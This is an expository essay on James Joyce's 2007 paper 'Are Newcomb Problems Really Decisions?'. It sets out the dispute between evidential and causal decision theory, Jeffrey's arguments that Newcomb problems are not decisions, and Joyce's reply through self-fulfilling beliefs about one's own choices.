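# James Joyce's "Are Newcomb Problems Really Decisions?" (2007)

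## What is a Newcomb problem, and why do two theories of choice disagree about it?

In *Are Newcomb Problems Really Decisions?* (2007), the philosopher James M. Joyce argues that a person who faces a Newcomb problem makes a real decision, and that such problems therefore count against evidential decision theory, one of the two main theories of rational choice. A Newcomb problem is a choice in which an act is evidence for some state of the world that it does not cause. Under evidential decision theory, a person should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. Richard Jeffrey, who gave the theory its standard form, wanted an account of choice that did not explicitly mention causes. He first tried to reconcile his account with Newcomb problems, and later concluded that they are not decisions at all. Joyce wrote his paper in reply to that conclusion.

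Joyce, who teaches at the University of Michigan, came to the dispute as a defender of the rival theory, causal decision theory, on which a person should choose the act that she expects to cause the best results. When he wrote *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), he thought that the theory gave the right answers in Newcomb problems but lacked a satisfactory representation theorem, a proof that anyone whose beliefs and preferences obey certain axioms will act as if she were maximising expected value as the theory defines it. Ethan Bolker had already proved a good one for Jeffrey's theory. Joyce proved a more general theorem that serves both theories, so neither has the better foundations.

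Three years later, in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions* (2002), Joyce answered Isaac Levi's objection that causal decision theory forces people to predict their own choices while they are still making them. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) draws on the 2002 and 2007 papers for a single account of how Joyce thinks deliberation works. The 2002 paper responds to Levi's attack on causal decision theory, though, while the 2007 paper responds to Jeffrey's defense of evidential decision theory.

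### The two boxes

Robert Nozick published the original case in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had thought of it. A person faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and left the box empty if it was two-boxing. She knows all of this, and she wants as much money as she can get.

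| | Opaque box holds the million | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick's own version differs slightly. A note in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) explains that both of his boxes are opaque and that he put no number on the predictor's accuracy, writing only of "enormous confidence" in it. Later writers made one box transparent to make the case easier to describe, and added numbers so they could calculate.

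Some notation helps here. Let A be the proposition that she takes both boxes and B the proposition that the opaque box is empty. Four conditional probabilities, all of them her own degrees of belief, describe how she thinks act and box go together:

- p = P(B | A), the probability that the box is empty given that she takes both
- p' = P(B | not A), the probability that it is empty given that she takes one
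- q = P(A | B), the probability that she takes both given that the box is empty
- q' = P(A | not B), the probability that she takes both given that the million is there

The letters come from Jeffrey's chapter *Decision*. If the predictor is good, p is much larger than p', and q is much larger than q'. The calculations below use only p and p', but q and q' matter a great deal to Jeffrey's argument against calling this a decision.

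### Two ways to score an act

Both theories rank acts by expected value, an average of the possible results weighted by probability. They differ over which probabilities to use. The evidential rule uses the probability of each state S given the act:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · u(A, S)

Here u(A, S) is the value to her of doing A when S holds, and the sum runs over all the states. Joyce calls V(A) the "news value" of A. It measures how pleased she should be to learn that she does A.

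The causal rule is, in the form used by Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*,

U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K)

Each K is what David Lewis called a dependency hypothesis, a full account of how the things she cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. The probability of K is unconditional, meaning that she does not revise it on the supposition that she performs the act. Evidence the act gives about things it does not cause therefore has no effect on the comparison.

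The causal rule accounts for the effects of acts through the K's. Suppose a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. One K is that she will pass whatever she does, another is that she will fail whatever she does, and a third is that she will pass if she studies and fail if she does not. The third captures any influence studying has on the result, and the more probable she finds it, the better studying looks. Newcomb's problem has no K of this third kind, because the predictor has already acted. The only two K's are that the opaque box is empty whichever option the agent takes and that it holds the million whichever option the agent takes. The first has probability P(B) and the second has probability 1 − P(B).

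Now let p = 0.99 and p' = 0.01, and count each dollar as one unit of value. The evidential scores are

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

One-boxing wins by a very wide margin. The causal scores are

U(one box) = (1 − P(B)) × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = (1 − P(B)) × $1,001,000 + P(B) × $1,000

and the second is $1,000 higher than the first whatever P(B) may be.

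P(B) does depend on her act probability, the probability she assigns to performing the act she is deliberating about, since P(B) = p · P(A) + p' · (1 − P(A)). If she is sure that she will take both boxes, P(B) is 0.99, and the causal scores are $11,000 for taking both and $10,000 for taking one. If she is sure that she will take one, the scores are $991,000 and $990,000. Both scores differ by $980,000 between the two cases, but taking both boxes always scores $1,000 more than taking one. So a causal decision theorist can give advice here without asking what the chooser expects to do.

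The disagreement does not need a near-perfect predictor either. With p and p' left open, one-boxing beats two-boxing in news value by

V(one box) − V(both boxes) = $1,000,000 × (p − p') − $1,000

which is positive whenever p − p' is greater than 0.001. A predictor who is right 50.1 percent of the time about each kind of chooser is good enough. Gallow, in a review of *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, tells a version of the story with a predictor who is right only 60 percent of the time. Put that figure into Nozick's boxes and one-boxing still scores $600,000 against $401,000.

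### The case for taking both

The best-known argument for two-boxing does not depend on probabilities. The opaque box either contains the million or is empty. If it contains the million, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing "dominates" one-boxing because it is better by $1,000 in either case.

Dominance reasoning is not always safe. The student could argue that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she should not study. Her mistake is to treat whether she passes as independent of whether she studies. Causal decision theorists say that the argument is sound when the act has no causal influence on the states, as with the boxes, and unsound when it has some, as with the exam. Evidential decision theorists apply the stricter test that the states must be *probabilistically*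 independent of the acts, and with p at 0.99 and p' at 0.01 they are not.

Wolfgang Schwarz, in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, presents a version of the argument in which a friend has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which option would leave the chooser better off. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full. So the chooser knows in advance what a fully informed well-wisher would tell her to do, and one-boxing means going against that advice.

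Schwarz also sets an exercise that shows how odd the evidential position can get. Before an evidential decision theorist chooses, the predictor threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless she pays $100,000. If she sees the contents, she will take both boxes, because her choice no longer gives her any evidence about what is in them. Refusing to pay therefore leads to two-boxing, which by the figures above is news worth $11,000 (assuming that the predictor is just as accurate about people who have looked). Paying and then one-boxing is worth $890,000. So by her own theory she should pay $100,000 to avoid learning a fact that bears directly on her choice.

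### The smoking gene

Predictors this good exist only in science fiction, and much of the literature uses a medical case instead. In the 1950s, the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take seriously the idea that smoking does not cause lung cancer, and that a gene both inclines its carriers to smoke and separately gives them cancer. Fisher was wrong, but suppose someone believes his hypothesis, mildly enjoys smoking, and very much wants to avoid cancer. Should she smoke?

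In the same notation, let A be that she smokes, B that she gets cancer, and C that she has the gene. C is a common cause of A and B, and there is no causal path from A to B. If she knew whether she had the gene, her smoking would give her no further evidence about cancer. Since she does not know, smoking is evidence of the gene and therefore of cancer, so p is greater than p'. The two-box problem has the same structure if the predictor relied on a scan of her brain, because the state of her brain at the time of the scan caused both the prediction and her later choice.

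Schwarz supplies numbers. Smoking without cancer is worth 1, and not smoking without cancer is worth 0. Smoking with cancer is worth −9, and not smoking with cancer is worth −10. With p = 0.8 and p' = 0.2,

V(smoke) = 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

V(don't smoke) = 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

The evidential rule recommends that she give up smoking, even though she is certain that quitting will not improve her health. The causal rule ranks smoking higher by exactly 1, whatever probability she gives to cancer.

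Joyce opens his 1999 book with a humorous version of this case. A gene makes people both gullible and interested in decision theory, and anyone who reads as far as page 3 has it. The reader is on page 2 and has to decide whether to turn the page. Like every Newcomb problem, this is a choice between what Joyce calls an "auspicious" act and an "efficacious" one. Stopping is auspicious because it would be a sign that the reader lacks the gene. Turning the page is efficacious because it would bring the small pleasure of finding the fallacies in the book.

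### Is it a counterexample?

Causal decision theorists use these cases to argue against the evidential rule. Their premises are that the rule picks one-boxing (or not smoking) and that this choice is irrational. If both are true, the rule is false.

One-boxers reject the second premise. They point out that almost everyone who took one box left with $1,000,000, almost everyone who took both left with $1,000, and the aim was to get money. The usual taunt is "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Causal decision theorists answer that the two groups did not have the same opportunities. The one-boxers were choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and they took the smaller sum. Schwarz makes a comparison with air travel, where people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but nobody gets rich by buying the ticket. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*,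 makes a different objection, that the evidential decision theorist's success in Newcomb problems does not generalise.

Still, a person who knows she will meet the predictor one day has good reason to become a one-boxer beforehand, because that would cause the million to be in the box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes how a causal decision theorist can accept this and still hold that one-boxing is a mistake when the day comes. That position is consistent, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks that being rational should leave a person better off.

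Joyce wrote in 1999 of a broad consensus that causal decision theory gets these cases right. Philosophers at large are more divided. In a 2020 survey cited in the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0 percent favoured taking two boxes and 31.2 percent favoured taking one.

Hardly anyone thinks that the believer in Fisher's gene should quit smoking, but in this case the first premise is in doubt. Suppose the gene makes people smoke by giving them a craving. The chooser can notice whether she has the craving, and once she has taken that into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about the gene. Then p = p', and the evidential rule favours smoking too. Philosophers call this the "tickle defence", and Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of evidential decision theory, endorses it. In a blog post on Ahmed's book, Schwarz (*Realistic Newcomb Problems*) objects that the defence assumes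 people know their own desires. Decision theory requires only that a person act on the desires she has, and she may be wrong about what they are. The objection seems right to me about what the theory requires, but it doesn't defeat the defence for anyone who does know her own desires.

Ahmed accepts one realistic Newcomb problem, a Prisoner's Dilemma between people who think alike. Two prisoners must each confess or stay silent. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. With A as "she confesses" and B as "her partner confesses", a prisoner who is 80 percent sure that her partner will match her has p = 0.8 and p' = 0.2. On the sentences in Schwarz's version, she should expect 4 years if she confesses and 2.4 if she stays silent, so the evidential rule favours silence. The causal rule still favours confessing.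 Neither answer is obviously wrong, so the case is weak evidence against either theory.

Jeffrey later questioned whether Newcomb's problem involves a choice to assess, without disputing either premise. In 1983, according to Slezak's *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (2005), he said that the problem may be seen as a rock on which Bayesianism, the general approach that measures belief by probability, must founder. By 2004 he no longer regarded it as a genuine decision problem.

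If he was right about that, the counterexample fails, because a theory of choice can give bad advice only to someone who has a choice. News value applies to more than acts. In Jeffrey's example, a person can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that she can't control the weather. If the person in front of the boxes can't control what she takes either, then $990,000 and $11,000 measure only how welcome each piece of news about herself would be, and a causal decision theorist can agree with both figures. The one-boxers would also lose their case, since there would be no act to recommend.

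## Why did Richard Jeffrey stop counting Newcomb problems as decisions?

Jeffrey at first treated Newcomb problems as decisions. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), he agreed with the causal theorists that the agent should take both boxes. He tried to get that answer from evidential decision theory by requiring acts to be ratifiable. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best on the supposition that the agent has finally decided on it. In what Jeffrey called its romantic form, the rule is "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen" (quoted in Sobel 1986, *Metatickles and Ratificationism*).

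### Deciding and doing

The test requires a gap between deciding on an act and performing it. People usually don't notice this gap, but a person can decide to take one box and then take both because her hand slips. She can therefore ask how likely the opaque box would be to hold the million if that happened.

Let D be her final decision to take only the opaque box. Jeffrey's assumption is that once she supposes D, her performance gives her no further evidence about the prediction. The predictor picked up on whatever leads her to decide as she does, and a slip of the hand has nothing to do with that. As before, A is taking both boxes and B is the opaque box being empty, so

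P(B | A and D) = P(B | not A and D) = e

where e is whatever probability she gives to an empty box after deciding on one-boxing. Given D, the evidential scores then take the same form as the causal scores, with e in place of P(B), and taking both boxes is ahead by $1,000 whatever e is.

Whether she has decided to take one box or both, she would prefer to take both because she would get $1,000 more. Two-boxing is therefore ratifiable, and one-boxing is not.

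Jeffrey applied the same reasoning to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Sobel's version, both prisoners serve four years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. For a prisoner who expects her partner to match her, silence is again the better news. But suppose she has finally decided to confess, and so is nearly sure that her partner will confess too. If carrying out her choice gives her no further evidence about him, she should expect about four years if she confesses and about ten if she stays silent. Confession is therefore ratifiable, and by a similar calculation silence is not.

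### When the slips match

Jeffrey knew of an exception to his remedy before the book came out. He says in the preface that it gives the right answer in "many (alas! not all)" of the awkward cases, and Sobel suspects that he added the parenthesis at the last minute. Bas van Fraassen had suggested the exception, which appears on page 20, and Jeffrey was still referring readers to that page of the 1990 edition years later. In this case, whatever might stop a prisoner from confessing after she has decided to would probably stop her partner as well. Even given her decision to confess, then, whether she actually confesses is evidence about whether he does. Confessing goes with about four years in prison and silence with about one, so silence is ratifiable and confession is not, although Jeffrey still thought that she should confess.

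The same problem can arise with the boxes. If the predictor is good enough to foresee slips of the hand as well as decisions, a woman who has decided on one box but finds herself taking both should expect the opaque box to be empty. Only one-boxing then passes the test.

Sobel finds van Fraassen's story hard to believe. A change of mind does not count as a slip, because the test supposes that the decision is final. That leaves things like a stroke or a secret dose of sodium pentothal, and it is hard to see why these would affect both prisoners or neither. He grants that the case is possible, which is enough to challenge a general rule, but he prefers his own objection.

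A man in a theatre wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He believes that the word "POPCORN" flashes on the screen, too fast for him to notice, if and only if popcorn is available. He also believes he is so suggestible that he will almost certainly go for popcorn if and only if the signal moves him to. Going would therefore be a near-certain sign of popcorn. If he finally decided to go, he would be nearly sure that there was popcorn, and being kept in his seat by something like a stroke would not be evidence against it. Going would still look better, so it is ratifiable. If he finally decided to stay but then found himself walking to the lobby, he would suspect that the signal was responsible and expect to find popcorn. Going therefore looks better even given a decision to stay, so staying is not ratifiable. Yet staying is the sensible choice, because he is nearly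 sure that there is no popcorn.

### Where causation comes back in

In the 2007 paper, Joyce concludes that Jeffrey's worries about ratifiability were not compelling, but that the valid arguments from ratifiability already presuppose causal decision theory. Joyce's 2009 talk and a paper by Brian Skyrms let us reconstruct how both claims could be true.

In the talk, Joyce calls an act causally ratifiable when it maximises causal expected utility on the supposition that the agent has irrevocably chosen it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, writes out a definition of this kind. For acts X and Y, let

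U(Y | X) = Σ P(K | X) · u(Y, K)

where each K is a state outside the agent's influence. This is the causal score Y would have if the agent learned that she was going to do X. Then X is ratifiable if U(X | X) is at least as great as U(Y | X) for every alternative Y. The probabilities come from supposing X, and they stay where they are when she asks how well Y would have done.

On this definition, the slips no longer matter. If van Fraassen's prisoner supposes that she confesses, she becomes nearly sure that her partner confesses too. Holding that fixed, she compares four years for confessing with ten for staying silent, so confession is ratifiable. If she supposes that she stays silent, she compares one year for silence with none for confessing, so silence is not ratifiable. Van Fraassen's case is a counterexample only for someone who tries to derive the independence of act and state from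 the evidence about slips.

But she is entitled to hold her partner's behaviour fixed only because she believes she has no influence over it. If the student with the exam held passing fixed in the same way, she would be making a mistake about causes, because she can influence whether she passes. Skyrms says openly that choosing the K's requires causal judgement. Jeffrey makes a similar judgement less openly when he assumes that a slip has nothing to do with what the predictor detected. So ratifiability gives the right answer about the boxes because it relies on the causal distinction that Jeffrey wanted to leave out.

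It also fails to make the two theories agree in other cases. Skyrms describes a "nice demon" who rewards people for doing what he predicted, with a payoff of 1 for the first act, 2 for the second, and nothing for a mismatch. The agent is certain that he predicts correctly, so the news values of the acts are 1 and 2 throughout deliberation. But an agent who settles on the first act is sure that the demon foresaw it, so the causal score of that act is 1 and the score of the other is 0. The evidential rule still ranks the second act higher. With a "mean demon", who punishes people for doing what he predicted, no act is ratifiable. In the blog post *Back to ratificationism?*, Schwarz counts this sort of failure to give an answer against the rule, though he adds that every existing version of decision theory gives no answer in some cases.

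### Which probabilities stay put?

Jeffrey still treated Newcomb problems as decisions when he recast ratifiability in papers of 1988 and 1993, but he later changed his mind. In *Subjective Probability*, a review of Jeffrey's last book, Fitelson (2005) reports that the book's final section renounces much of what Jeffrey had been saying about Newcomb problems for years. Jeffrey's online chapter *Decision* reaches the same conclusion as the book and sets out his argument in detail.

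Jeffrey starts from the fact that if A makes B more probable, then B makes A more probable, so we cannot tell from a correlation which of them promotes the other. Like Frank Arntzenius, he proposes looking at how an agent's probabilities change over time. An agent treats A as promoting B if P(B | A) is greater than P(B | not A) and both probabilities stay constant while P(A) varies. Jeffrey calls this constancy rigidity.

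Suppose again that the student is deciding whether to study, and that she gives herself a 0.9 chance of passing if she studies and 0.3 if she does not. At first she is as likely to study as not, so her probability of passing is 0.6, and the probability that she studied, given that she passes, is 0.75. If her probability of studying then rises to 0.8, her probability of passing rises to 0.78, and the probability that she studied, given that she passes, rises to about 0.92. The probabilities of passing given each act are rigid, since they stay at 0.9 and 0.3 throughout, but the probabilities of the acts given the result are not.

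For Jeffrey, an agent faces a decision when she regards the probabilities of her acts as driving her other probabilities, and the act probabilities change because she deliberates. As long as p and p' are rigid, the news value of each act also stays constant. Evidential decision theory then needs no causal supplement, provided that Newcomb problems are excluded.

Jeffrey's criterion raises a problem for the woman with the boxes whether or not p and p' change while she makes up her mind. If they stay at 0.99 and 0.01, she is treating her choice as emptying or filling the opaque box, although she believes that the predictor has already acted. If they change, the expected values of $990,000 and $11,000 are based only on her initial probabilities, and she has no reason to choose by them.

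### The odds on one's own act

Jeffrey also complains that a Newcomb problem comes with too much information. We are told how well acts predict states (p and p') and also how well states predict acts (q and q'). Recall that q is P(A | B), the probability that she takes both boxes given that the opaque one is empty. There are two ways to write the probability that she takes both and the box is empty, and two ways to write the probability that she takes one and the box is empty:

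p · P(A) = q · P(B)

p' · P(not A) = (1 − q) · P(B)

Divide the first equation by the second, so that P(B) cancels, and rearrange:

P(A) / P(not A) = q · p' / ((1 − q) · p)

Three of the four numbers therefore fix the odds on her own act. With p = 0.99, p' = 0.01 and q = 0.99, the odds are even and P(A) is 1/2. If q is 0.9, the odds are 1 to 11 and P(A) is 1/12. But a person who makes up her mind has to end with P(A) near 1 or near 0, which she cannot do while all three numbers stay fixed. Jeffrey says that in a normal decision problem nobody mentions q, and it is free to vary.

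The formula is correct, but it supports Jeffrey's argument less than it seems to. Suppose 1,200 people have met the predictor and 100 of them took both boxes. Of those 100, 99 found the opaque box empty, as did 11 of the 1,100 who took one. So 110 people had an empty box, and 99 of them, or 0.9, had taken both. Learning that q is 0.9 therefore amounts to learning that one person in twelve takes both boxes. Someone setting the problem can leave that out, since the evidential calculation uses only p and p', and Jeffrey concedes that the odds are not fixed unless all the values are. Even if the agent does learn it, that doesn't settle whether she has to adopt 1/12 as the probability of her own act, and this is the step Joyce attacks.

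### Jeffrey's smoker

The fuller argument is about the smoker who believes in Fisher's gene. Jeffrey gives her these probabilities:

- a = 0.9, that she continues to smoke if she has the gene
- a' = 0.5, that she continues if she lacks it
- b = 0.2, that she gets cancer if she has the gene
- b' = 0.01, that she gets cancer if she lacks it
- c = 0.3, that she has the gene

Smoking and cancer are independent once the gene is given. Her probability of continuing is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.62. To find the probability of cancer given that she continues, add up the ways of doing both and divide by 0.62:

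p = (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.7) / 0.62 = 0.0575 / 0.62 ≈ 0.093

The same calculation for quitting gives

p' = (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.7) / 0.38 = 0.0095 / 0.38 = 0.025

With Jeffrey's values for the outcomes, quitting starts out ahead by 1.8. But her beliefs about the gene make a, a', b and b' rigid, while p and p' shift as c changes. If she became certain that she had the gene, p and p' would both go to 0.2, and continuing would be ahead by 4.2. If she became certain that she lacked it, both would go to 0.01, and continuing would be ahead by 4.96. She would rather continue smoking in either case, so her initial preference for quitting came entirely from not knowing whether she has the gene.

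A causal decision theorist would stop there and tell her to go on smoking. Jeffrey agrees that continuing is the better outcome for her but denies that it is an option. Whatever she learns about the gene, her probability of continuing stays between 0.5 and 0.9. She sees herself as already committed to one of two gambles, with odds of 9 to 1 or 1 to 1 on smoking, in which "you yourself are the chance mechanism". She is not so much making up her mind as "trying to discover how it is already made up". Jeffrey says much the same about the Prisoner's Dilemma between people who think alike. The prisoner lacks information about what is moving her, which is different from being undecided.

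Jeffrey partly acknowledges a difficulty here, since he allows that ordinary deliberation may also be a matter of finding out what sort of person one is. In his model of an ordinary decision, a and a' are stable too. Suppose that the student has a 0.9 chance of studying if she has a diligent temperament and 0.5 if she does not. Her probability of studying is confined to the same range as the smoker's probability of smoking, yet Jeffrey would say that she has a decision to make. He points out that her temperament affects the exam only through her studying, while the gene affects cancer directly. This difference explains why smoking is misleading evidence about the effects of smoking, but not why the smoker has any less control over whether she smokes than the student has over whether she studies.

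Joyce's 2009 talk contains a case with the same structure, which he takes from Andy Egan. A brain lesion gives 70 percent of those who have it the nerve to shoot a king, but makes their hands shake so that they would miss. People without the lesion shoot only 10 percent of the time and never miss. Joyce considers two ways the agent might update her beliefs as she deliberates. In "free" updating, the probability of the lesion given each act stays fixed, which is Jeffrey's rigidity. In "constrained" updating, the probability of each act given the lesion (or its absence) stays fixed, so her probability of shooting must stay between 0.1 and 0.7. Joyce prefers constrained updating here, though he admits he has no principled argument against free updating. He still says the agent sees herself as choosing the constrained changes. Jeffrey and Joyce can therefore agree about how the probabilities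 change and still disagree about whether anyone is making a decision.

### Escher's staircase

For the two-box problem, Jeffrey replaces the gene with an urn that holds tickets marked "1" and "2" in an unknown proportion. The chooser and the predictor each draw one. The chooser at first regards every proportion as equally likely, so p − p' is 1/3, far above the 0.001 at which the evidential rule switches to two-boxing. As she deliberates, her opinion shifts towards nearly all the tickets being of one kind. This makes p − p' equal to 1/(t + 3), where t measures how far her opinion has shifted, so the rule favours both boxes once t passes 997. By then she is about 99.9 percent sure of what she will do. The same happens whichever kind of ticket she comes to expect, so even someone increasingly sure she will take one box ends up judging that two would be better. One-boxing stays ahead until the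 moment of decision only if the predictor is perfect, and Jeffrey finds such a predictor "very hard to swallow as a real possibility".

Jeffrey ends the chapter by comparing Newcomb problems to Escher's staircase, on which people keep climbing and arrive back where they started. Each step in the drawing looks right, but the whole is impossible. Likewise, a person can believe that an act is evidence for a state, that she has no influence over the state, and that the act is up to her. Jeffrey thinks that each belief makes sense but that together they do not describe a decision. Slezak takes the comparison further, arguing that the predictor's success cannot fit any causal structure and that there is no right choice.

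Jeffrey himself calls the predictor's high accuracy a red herring, and a predictor who is right 50.1 percent of the time doesn't seem impossible. This makes the comparison less convincing than it would be if the impossibility depended on the predictor's powers. The flaw would have to lie in the chooser's view of her own act.

Jeffrey admits that the original Newcomb problem differs from the smoker's in whether the acts seem available. People who have repeatedly "quit" smoking know that they can resolve to do something and then not do it, so quitting may not simply be an option for them. But "surely you can reach out and take both boxes, or just the opaque box," he writes, and if the chooser can do either, she cannot be committed to a gamble between them. To make the two cases alike, Jeffrey has to set a close to 1 and a' close to 0, so that the gene almost determines what the smoker does.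 The chooser would then regard herself as already committed to one act, and finding out which one would tell her what is in the box. However, Jeffrey gives no reason beyond the correlation itself to think that she could not choose the other act.

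## How does Joyce argue that the chooser still has a decision to make?

Joyce can grant that the woman in front of the boxes has a great deal of evidence about how acts and boxes go together. He denies that this evidence settles what she should expect herself to do. By making up her mind she produces new evidence about her act, and the new evidence outweighs the old. The 2007 paper draws on an account of deciding that Joyce worked out in 2002, and together the two papers give this argument:

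1. She believes that her decision will cause her act.
2. While she deliberates, a belief about what she is deciding is self-fulfilling, meaning that it comes true because she holds it.
3. So when she comes to believe that she is deciding to take both boxes, she gains evidence that she will take both, and this evidence outweighs any earlier correlation between acts and boxes.
4. The earlier correlations therefore put no limit on how probable she may think either act.
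5. She can regard either act as hers to choose, so she faces a real decision. The evidential rule gives her bad advice about it, and is therefore false.

The first two steps come from the 2002 paper and the rest from the 2007 paper.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

Joyce calls the first step Efficacy. Write dA for her deciding to take both boxes and dN for her deciding to take only one. Efficacy requires that

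P(A | dA) = 1 and P(not A | dN) = 1

and that she thinks the decision brings the act about. All her evidence about what she will do is then evidence about what she will decide. This may seem only to push Jeffrey's problem back a stage, since she could have plenty of evidence about her decisions too. Joyce answers that beliefs about one's own present decisions are unlike most other beliefs.

Joyce takes the idea of "epistemic freedom" from the philosopher David Velleman, who says that people have it when they could believe any of several incompatible things and be right whichever they believed. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, gives the example of Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading. On Velleman's view, she has a standing desire to know what she is doing, so she tends to do what she expects to do. If her other motives are fairly evenly balanced,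 believing that she will do either one is enough to make her do it.

In Joyce's 2002 version, the belief is about the decision itself. Tamsin decides to go to bed by becoming sure, as she deliberates, that she is deciding to go to bed. Joyce compares this to promising. A man who says "I hereby promise" doesn't need to check beforehand whether he is likely to promise, because he makes the promise by saying the words. Fernandes notes that the 2007 version also covers beliefs that share a common cause with the act. Such a belief can be excellent evidence for the act without causing it.

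In Joyce's account, a deliberator's confidence that she is deciding on an act rises and falls with how good the act looks to her, and she has decided once she is certain. Forming beliefs about tomorrow's weather this way would be wishful thinking, but her belief about her decision is self-fulfilling, so each rise in her confidence gives her more evidence that she is deciding on that act.

Fernandes objects that a belief can be justified once someone holds it even if it wasn't justified beforehand. In her example, a boy, Carlo, gets whatever he expects Santa to bring, because his mother finds out what he expects and buys it. He knows from past Christmases that these beliefs come true. Still, before he believes he will get a toy bear, he has no good reason to expect one rather than something else.

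The objection is a serious problem for the view that a decision is just a belief, but it does less damage to Joyce's reply to Jeffrey. Even if deciding is forming an intention and the belief comes afterwards, a woman who has just decided to take both boxes has far better evidence about what she will do than any record of past choosers could give her. That is enough for Joyce to deny that the record binds her.

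### When may she ignore the evidence?

Joyce calls his conclusion the evidential autonomy thesis. In a passage from the 2007 paper that Liu and Price quote, he says that someone who is deliberating and considers herself free "need not proportion her beliefs about her own acts to the antecedent evidence". A footnote limits the thesis to acts that she is deliberating about now and that she thinks depend only on her decision.

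Suppose again that one person in twelve takes both boxes. The evening before her choice, a woman who knows nothing unusual about herself should give herself a 1/12 chance of taking both. While she is deciding in front of the boxes, she need not keep that estimate.

The thesis applies only when the act depends on nothing but the agent's decision, so it does not allow a smoker who has repeatedly failed to quit to disregard her record. Jeffrey's view is most plausible for people like her, and Joyce can accept it in their case without accepting it for the woman with the boxes.

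Liu and Price ask when this autonomy is supposed to begin. Imagine a coin with "The result is Heads" written on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up makes itself true, yet someone could have good evidence beforehand about how the coin will land. If autonomy means only that nobody needs the old evidence once the choice is over, the coin has it too. If autonomy holds before the choice, self-verification cannot fully explain it, because the coin's sentences also verify themselves.

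Liu and Price think Joyce is best read as saying that autonomy holds during the choice. That seems right, and it distinguishes the chooser from the coin, since how the coin lands doesn't depend on which side looks better. This reading also fits a case from Joyce's 2009 talk, in which the agent starts with an act probability taken from statistics about other people and revises it as she compares her options. The woman with the boxes could likewise start at 1/12. The old evidence would then affect her starting probability, but Jeffrey needs it to restrict the probability she can end with.

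### What else has to change?

With p and q at 0.99 and p' at 0.01, Jeffrey's formula makes the odds on her own act even. According to the autonomy thesis she does not have to stay there. The formula is a theorem of probability, though, so if P(A) moves, at least one of the other numbers has to move with it. Free updating keeps p and p' fixed, and constrained updating keeps q and q' fixed. Suppose that she becomes 95 percent confident of taking both boxes:

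| | At the start | After free updating | After constrained updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A), she takes both | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| P(B), the box is empty | 0.5 | 0.941 | 0.959 |
| p | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9996 |
| p' | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| q | 0.99 | 0.9995 | 0.99 |
| q' | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| News value of one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $808,000 |
| News value of both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $1,400 |

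In the free column, P(B) is 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.941. The new q is the probability that she takes both and finds the box empty, 0.9405, divided by 0.941. Similarly, the new q' is 0.0095 / 0.059. Her estimate of the chance that she takes both boxes, supposing the million is there, has therefore risen from 1 percent to 16 percent. She trusts the predictor as much as before, but she is now so sure of taking both that, even supposing the million is there, she takes seriously the possibility that he was wrong about her.

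Free updating therefore answers Jeffrey's complaint that q is fixed. The chooser has an initial value for q before she begins to deliberate. That value is evidence about what she will do, and the autonomy thesis allows her to disregard it.

It also appears to support Jeffrey. He takes fixed values of p and p' as the sign that a chooser treats her act as a cause, so a woman who updates freely would count as thinking that she empties the opaque box by taking both. But rigidity is a poor test of causal belief. Someone peering at a barometer in bad light may grow more confident that the reading is low, while her probability of a storm given a low reading stays the same because she is learning only about the reading. She does not think that barometers cause storms.

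*Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) likewise keeps the predictor's accuracy fixed for each act, so the agent can grow more confident that she will choose one act without losing confidence in the predictor. Jeffrey could answer that the person with the barometer is observing, while the woman with the boxes is supposed to be deciding. The cases do differ in this way, but she can make a decision and also treat it as evidence of what the predictor foresaw.

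### Murder Lesion

Joyce discusses free updating in connection with Murder Lesion, the case of the king and the brain lesion, but he is not committed to it. Shooting is worth 10 if the agent kills the king and −10 if she misses, and not shooting is worth 0. In her population, 30 percent have the lesion, which would make her miss. Her initial probability of shooting is 0.28, and the causal score of shooting is 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4.

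Shooting looks better at first, so she starts to lean towards it. As she does, she becomes more confident that she has the lesion. When her probability of having the lesion reaches 0.5, both acts score 0 and she has no reason to lean further. Both methods of updating take her to this point, but free updating leaves her with a 0.6 probability of shooting and constrained updating with 0.4. Joyce's conclusion that a rational agent ends up leaning towards sparing the king therefore depends on the method of updating.

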